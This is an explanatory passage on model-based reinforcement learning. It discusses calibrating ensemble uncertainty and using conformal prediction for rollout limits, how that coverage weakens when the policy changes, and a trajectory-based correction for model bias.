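In the shared rollout from the table, the multiplier would be 5 at step 1, 24 at step 5 and 45 at step 10. If the designer allowed an error of at most 0.1, the agent would end the rollout after 3 steps, even though disagreement had barely changed. The designer still chooses the limit, but can express it as a distance or an angle instead of a disagreement score.

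Multiplying every disagreement score by the same constant would not change when MACURA or NEUBAY stops a rollout. Both set their thresholds from the ensemble's own disagreement, so doubling every score would also double the threshold. Calibration changes their decisions only if the multiplier depends on the step or the state.

Even when the ensemble's spread matches the typical error, some errors will be much larger than expected. Conformal prediction, which sets error limits from held-out data, can guarantee a minimum chance that an error stays within its limit. Suppose we have 99 independent held-out trajectories. We divide each trajectory's error at step 10 by its spread at step 10 and use the 90th smallest ratio as a multiplier. For a new trajectory from the same source, the chance that its step-10 error is at most its spread times this multiplier is at least 90%. This holds even if all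 the ensemble members share a bias.

The guarantee holds on average over trajectories, so the limit could fail much more often in a particular part of the environment. The guarantee also applies only to step 10. To cover a whole rollout, the designer would use the largest ratio from any step of each held-out trajectory.

Good calibration does not ensure good decisions. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) compared four types of model on a simulated navigation task, and all four passed a calibration test. An agent that planned with an ensemble collided in 36% to 40% of episodes, compared with 10% to 14% in three runs with a recurrent model. The paper concludes that multi-step accuracy does not explain the planning results across the four types either, although the recurrent model was more accurate than the ensemble over ten steps, with an average error of about 0.72 compared with 0.90.

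### What happens when the policy changes

The conformal guarantee assumes that new trajectories come from the same policy as the held-out ones. We can work out how quickly it weakens if the policy changes but the environment and the starting states do not. Let ε_π be the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies' action distributions in any state. After k steps, the distance between the two policies' trajectory distributions is at most 1 − (1 − ε_π)ᵏ, so the guaranteed coverage can fall by that amount. Starting from 90%, this gives:

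| Steps | Coverage still guaranteed if ε_π = 0.02 | If ε_π = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 80% |
| 10 | 72% | 25% |
| 50 | 26% | None |

These are worst cases, and the real coverage may be much higher. But for a deterministic policy, changing the action in a single state makes ε_π equal to 1, so this argument gives no guarantee.

An online agent can recalibrate with new trajectories after each policy update, but it must choose the new policy before it can collect them. Fröhlich, Zeilinger and colleagues (2021), in *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning*, express the difficulty as a bound:

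real improvement ≥ improvement in the model − error for the new policy − error for the old policy

Each error is the difference between a policy's return in the model and in the real environment. Suppose the model predicts that an update will raise the return by 20, and the old policy's error is 5. If the new policy's error is also 5, the real return must rise by at least 10. If the new policy's error is 20, the real return could fall. Existing trajectories measure the old policy's error, but the new policy's error depends on how well the model generalises. An offline agent cannot collect trajectories from the new policy to measure that error.

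Fröhlich and colleagues use real trajectories to correct the model's predictions directly, instead of calibrating its uncertainty. For a recorded transition from s to s′ under action a, their method predicts the result of a new state and action as

corrected next state = s′ + f(new state, new action) − f(s, a)

where f is the model's mean prediction. If the new state and action match the recorded ones, the two model terms cancel and the method returns the real next state, however biased the model is.

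Suppose again that the true rule is s′ = s, and that the model multiplies the state by 1.025 at each step. A recorded trajectory stays at 1, but a new action moves the agent to 1.2. After ten more steps, the true state is still 1.2, while the uncorrected model predicts about 1.54 and the corrected one about 1.26. The correction therefore reduces the error from about 0.34 to 0.06. The remaining error comes from the model's prediction of the difference between the two trajectories.

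The method adds no settings to tune, and it made existing model-based algorithms more data-efficient in tests on two sets of simulated control tasks, especially on the harder set. It assumes that the model generalises well to new actions, so relying on the model far from its training data is still risky.
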